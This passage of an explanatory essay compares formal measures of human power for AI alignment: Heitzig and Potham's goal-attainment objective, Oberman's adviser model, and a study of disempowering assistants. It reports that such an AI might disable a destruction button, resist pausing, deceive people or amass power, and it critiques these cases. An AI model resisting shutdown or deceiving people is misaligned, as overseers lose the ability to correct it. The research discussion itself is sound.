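where p is the share of interactions in which people get what they were trying to get, and q is the share of all possible goals that an average interaction satisfies. The right-hand side is the divergence between two coins with these probabilities. Suppose there are four goals and each interaction satisfies one of them. If people succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 1.37 bits, and if they succeed 25% of the time, as chance would have it, it is 0. But if they never succeed, it rises to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. Anyone who uses the bound to monitor a system must therefore check that p is above q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise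 against training a system on this number, since that would corrupt the measurement.

### An objective based on attaining goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the source of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' measure of individual power, proposes that an AI should base its actions directly on goal attainment. The AI considers many goals that a person might have, without trying to find out which they have, and predicts how well the person would do at each. This prediction, C(g), includes a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which rewards reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses.

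Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. On a long menu, the small chances of picking each wrong option add up.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2.00 |
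| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An AI that maximized empowerment would keep adding options, while one that used individual power would stop at about 19. That still seems like a lot for someone who picks wrongly almost half the time, but a larger ζ would lower the number.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all the people and ξ controls how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. (This ξ is a number, not a path.) With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, P is slightly negative, although the plain sum has gone from 2 bits to 10. No gain for one person can make up for the other's loss of their last bit. A further formula combines P over time and across uncertain outcomes. The AI then tends to choose actions with high scores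 without always taking the highest, because the formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

Heitzig and Potham derive how such an AI would behave in several small models. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. For example, it would ask once if people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does not do too much harm. It would also commit to predictable responses, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

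The AI would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help permanently. In one numerical example, where the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press the button in fewer than about one in eleven steps. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since the AI resists only when resisting increases human power by its own measure. But the AI is then relying on its own estimate of how useful it is, and people are most likely to need the button when that estimate is wrong.

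The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The AI might deceive people about each other's intentions if false beliefs led them to cooperate better. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It could also settle on a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, which would make its plans look more empowering than they are. To keep people from depending too much on the AI, the paper suggests making it assume that it might break down or turn against them at any time. All of this comes from theory and small worked cases, and the paper leaves efficient calculation and experiments to later work.

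### When the AI can only give advice

An AI that only talks cannot lock doors or disconnect switches, so any power it takes from people has to pass through what they decide to do. In Oberman's model of an adviser, ε is the fraction of the time that a person follows the advice. Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over possible preferences, because the person has particular ones.
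- It must measure the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the outcomes happen to be.
- The adviser's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and it must equal that of an AI acting directly if the person always obeys.
- One must be able to subtract two values to find out how much the person has lost.

Turner's power measure does not meet these conditions because it averages over many reward functions and gives a high score to a place that provides rewards regardless of what one does. Empowerment meets the first two conditions but not the last, because we cannot tell from a loss in bits what the person wanted and can no longer get.

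Oberman instead defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says:

W = max over the person's policies of ( min over the adviser's messages of V ),

where V is the total discounted value by the person's own standards. The person's policy here covers only the times they do not follow the advice.

In Oberman's main example, a person chooses at each round between a hard but worthwhile task, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Suppose they follow advice 10% of the time. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, they get 0.9 per round. If it always recommends the hard task, they get the full 1, but W is still 0.9 per round because the adviser could switch to recommending the easy task. The person's empowerment over which task gets done is 0.763 bits with either adviser, the same as at the lamp, because in both cases one of their two choices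 fails 10% of the time. Empowerment therefore reflects their partial loss of control, but not whether the advice is harming them.

Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend any action available to the person, W never increases as ε rises, whatever the person values. The total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 5 out of a possible 10. A person who follows advice one time in twenty could therefore lose up to half of what they might have secured, if a single wrong action has lasting consequences.

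An adviser that earns approval has a reason to raise ε if people who rely on it approve more readily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found meaningful potential for disempowerment. They warn that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently undermine users' long-term empowerment, and suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time. They found potential for disempowerment rather than a measured loss of control, so their finding supports the concern behind Oberman's model but doesn't confirm its equations.

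The model leaves out two ways people can lose power. An adviser might change what a person wants, and a person's unaided skills might fade from lack of use. Someone who had forgotten how to do the hard task would be worse off even if they stopped following the advice.

### Bits or attainment

The swapped interface and the long menu are good reasons to measure attainment. Bits measure whether a person's choices make a difference, but not whether it is the difference they intended. The usual argument for bits is that nobody has to write a list of goals, which is a bigger advantage than it may seem.

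In the hall with the doors and switches, attainment gives the right answer because the list of goals includes the four rooms and leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham worry that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others, and they consider making every possible state a goal. With that list, a person who has three steps can reach 64 patterns of switches, so their individual power is 6 bits. If the doors work instead, they can be in the hall or in one of four rooms, which is 2.32 bits. (Both figures leave out the discount for delay.) Attainment is therefore higher with the useless switches, as empowerment was, so whoever writes the list has to supply the judgement that rooms matter and switches don't.

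Attainment can also count outcomes that people have no influence over. Suppose a timer turns a lamp on and off at alternate steps. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person who wants the lamp on will attain this goal within a step, and so will a person who wants it off. Their individual power is the same as if they had a perfectly reliable button, about 1 bit if the penalty for delay is small. Their empowerment over the lamp, however, is 0 bits with the timer and 1 bit with the button. Adding the goal of keeping the lamp on for an hour would reveal the difference, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that concern a whole path, but again someone has to think of adding it.

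Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI starts by weighting every goal equally and adjusts the weights as it learns what people want. This would reduce the weight of the switches, but it would also bring back the guessing about what people want that assistance through empowerment was meant to avoid.

Low empowerment is still a useful warning, because the chain of bounds limits how much people can attain with little influence. With four equally likely and mutually exclusive goals, a person with half a bit of empowerment can succeed at most about 65% of the time on average, and a person with none can do no better than chance. High empowerment doesn't show that people can reach their goals, since the person with the working switches had 9 bits and could not reach any of theirs.
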